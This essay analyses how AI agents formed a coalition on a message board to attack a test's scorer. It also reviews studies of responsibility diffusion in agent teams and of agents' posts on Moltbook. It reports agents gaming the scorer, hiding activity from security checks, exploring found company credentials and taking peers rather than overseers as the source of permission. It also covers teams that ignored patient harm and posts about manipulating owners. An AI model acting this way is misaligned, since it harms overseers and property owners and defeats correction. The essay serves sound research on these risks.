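When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them joined the attack. Participation stood at about 20 per cent until one agent confirmed that a method worked, then rose within hours. These agents were not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, because most of the others never found the board.

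The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
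| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, returning favours | 21 |

About 60 agents joined the attack mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. That leaves only about ten that could have joined mainly to help peers. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most agents joined because they thought the attack would be useful.

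The agents also faced the same obstacle. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A shared obstacle can help create group identity, as it did among Sherif's boys, so its presence doesn't rule group identity out. Unlike a shared obstacle alone, group identity would lead agents to keep helping each other when it no longer served the goal, and the volunteers are some evidence that they would.

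About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one model, an unreleased research system, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model that read the same messages will often make the same choice. For example, two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently. The 90 per cent figure may therefore be closer to one decision repeated hundreds of times than to hundreds of individuals swayed by a crowd. But agents also copied each other knowingly. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Chen's agents likewise tended to do whatever they had seen their group do.

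Another possible explanation is training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and thinks this habit spread to improvised channels. An agent with this habit may treat any agent's request as an instruction, whether or not it sees the sender as a member of its group. A quarter of the agents in the table gave an assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining.

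### "Swarm" and "collective"

The agents gave names to the group they had joined. One reacted to the board with "Wow huge distributed agent swarm", and another wrote, "We should obey collective." *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an online forum post, argues that the word "swarm" may have affected how agents behaved. An agent that thinks of itself as part of a swarm might imitate the others, accept work that doesn't help with its own task, and pass the name on in its messages. The post cites research in which a model's context changed what it identified with, which in turn changed its decisions.

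A commenter replied that the agents may simply have helped others in the hope of getting help back. The post's author accepted that this explanation better fits one extract, where an agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." The agent uses "collective" here while weighing what it might gain.

The extracts are too few to settle the matter. Agents also wrote of "peers" and "other agents", and "swarm" is a common technical term for many machines acting together. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty extracts of reasoning word for word, so they paraphrased the rest. In their report, "altruistic" appears only in the paraphrases, so it may be the investigators' word rather than the agents'. Someone with the full transcripts could check whether agents used "swarm" more often over time, and whether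 those that used it took greater risks for the group.

### How the agents regarded people

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people or reporting the activity elsewhere, and none did. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to notify anyone ("We can notify? No user."). A few raised the alarm on the message board instead.

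The agents had come to treat the board as an authority. One agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent. One of them vetoed the email because the owner would probably not want to be contacted, and the first agent obeyed. Another agent came across a company's credentials, noted that nobody on the board had placed a hold on them, and apparently concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Both agents looked to their peers for permission rather than to OpenAI or the people whose property was involved. This matters for oversight because a group of agents can replace its overseers as the source of permission without opposing them.

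Neither report describes agents treating people as a rival group. When agents tried to hide what they were doing, they were nearly always trying to get past automated scorers and security checks. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, and the vetoed email shows some regard for a stranger. Most agents seem not to have taken people into account, although Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the damage. But no person took part in the board, and there is no reported case of an agent choosing between helping a person and helping a peer, so it is unknown which they would have favoured.

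The way the investigators searched the transcripts is also a problem, because they had too much material to read themselves and gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it once described a deceptive act without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. A long transcript written from one side could lead a model to adopt that side's point of view without any favouritism, and repeating the search with another company's model would help to show whether that was the cause.

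### Diffusion of responsibility

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens to AI agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

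The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent on the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for the two other models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it would harm patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to treat it as someone else's job.

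The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across the models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a scale from 0 to 1. After they allowed for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 0.039:

share explained = (0.241 − 0.039) ÷ 0.241 ≈ 84 per cent

This is a statistical adjustment, so it can't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

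Diffusion of responsibility could explain why the Hugging Face agents that saw a problem decided it was not their task to report it, and it requires no loyalty to other AIs. But it doesn't explain why agents joined the attack or gave up their own tasks, or why those that did speak up addressed the board. Nobody knows whether an agent working alone would have alerted people. OpenAI found that agents had also cheated and probed systems on their own during training, so they did not need a group to misbehave.

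Instructions may affect how agents behave more than the presence of other agents does. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over a hundred times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. Developers could also give agents an easy way to report to a person, and measure whether agents use it less when other agents are present.

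### Agents on a social network

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days it was world news, partly because of manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to investigate who was behind them. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Li measured irregularity as follows:

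coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) ÷ (average gap)

Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent whose gaps average four hours scores 0.25 if the standard deviation is one hour and 1.5 if it is six hours. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, about 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 55 per cent scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. None of the six themes that went viral, including the anti-human manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

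The timing of posts is an indirect sign of human involvement, and it was unrelated to promotional wording and the other signs of prompting that Li looked for in the posts. It also can't reveal all human influence, because the owner of an agent that posts on schedule may have written its personality. Li cites more direct evidence from security researchers and journalists, who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents and that people could post as any agent.

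Posts that set agents against humans were rare, whoever wrote them. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, searched 1.08 million posts for general claims about humans and used GPT-5.1 to classify the 17,343 sentences they found. Of these, 5,248 were judgements of humans' competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. About 73 per cent of the judgements were negative, which is roughly 3,800 sentences, or one for every 280 posts. Most of the negative sentences were about competence, such as claims that people are slow or fail to notice things. Only about 600, or one for every 1,800 posts, were about humans' morality or friendliness. The search covered only particular phrasings, so the true numbers are probably higher.

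A small number of posts were openly hostile. Some described human supervision as a leash, and others discussed how to manipulate an agent's owner. Of the 36 posts that used insults such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that repeated the insult, and in five cases the commenter had not used such a term before. Xu and colleagues can't show that reading the posts caused commenters to repeat the insults.

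The agents on Moltbook did not form much of a group with each other, either. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days and found that 91 per cent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Agents mostly followed the steps listed in the site's instruction files. For example, they ignored advice to upvote good posts until the site made upvoting one of those steps.

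Agents did not consistently reject outsiders. Xu and colleagues compared the responses agents got in communities where they were regulars with the responses they got elsewhere. Newcomers at first seemed to get better responses, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared each agent with its own average. *MoltNet* (2026) found less conflict in agents' comments than in human comments on Reddit.

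*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found the phrase "my human" in 9.4 per cent of messages from Moltbook's first three and a half days. The phrase marks the writer as an agent, but it also expresses a tie to a particular person and doesn't suggest hostility. A third of the messages were exact copies of popular templates, so the figure may be weak evidence about individual agents.

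The more than 100,000 agents on Moltbook formed less of a coalition than 1,200 agents that were all trying to beat the same test. Moltbook's agents had no shared task and little to gain from one another, so both the reciprocity account and Sherif's work would predict this difference. The difference also suggests that bringing many agents together is not enough to make them act as a group.

### What records and experiments can each show

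Agents in laboratory studies usually get their group from a label, and a program often decides whom they meet. The agents on the message board instead chose whom to work with, invented their own rules and recruited new members over several days. Only a record of real activity could have shown that such a coalition can form without anyone planning it, or that agents would rebuild one after its messages were wiped. These agents were OpenAI's, but Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

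Records of incidents are a biased sample because people investigate the groups that cause damage. Agents that met, exchanged a few notes and returned to their tasks would attract little attention. The records also lack a comparison group. The agents on the board shared a model, a kind of task, an obstacle and a habit of collaborating, so nobody can tell from the transcripts which of these mattered most. In Lee's simulated trust networks, by contrast, hiding the labels was enough to show that the labels caused the bias.

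Researchers could combine the two methods by showing a saved copy of the board to new agents in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time. They could make the tasks solvable, say that the messages came from another company's models, or attribute the request "please honor commit" to a human colleague. If agents gave up their task as readily for the human, loyalty to other AIs would be an unlikely explanation.
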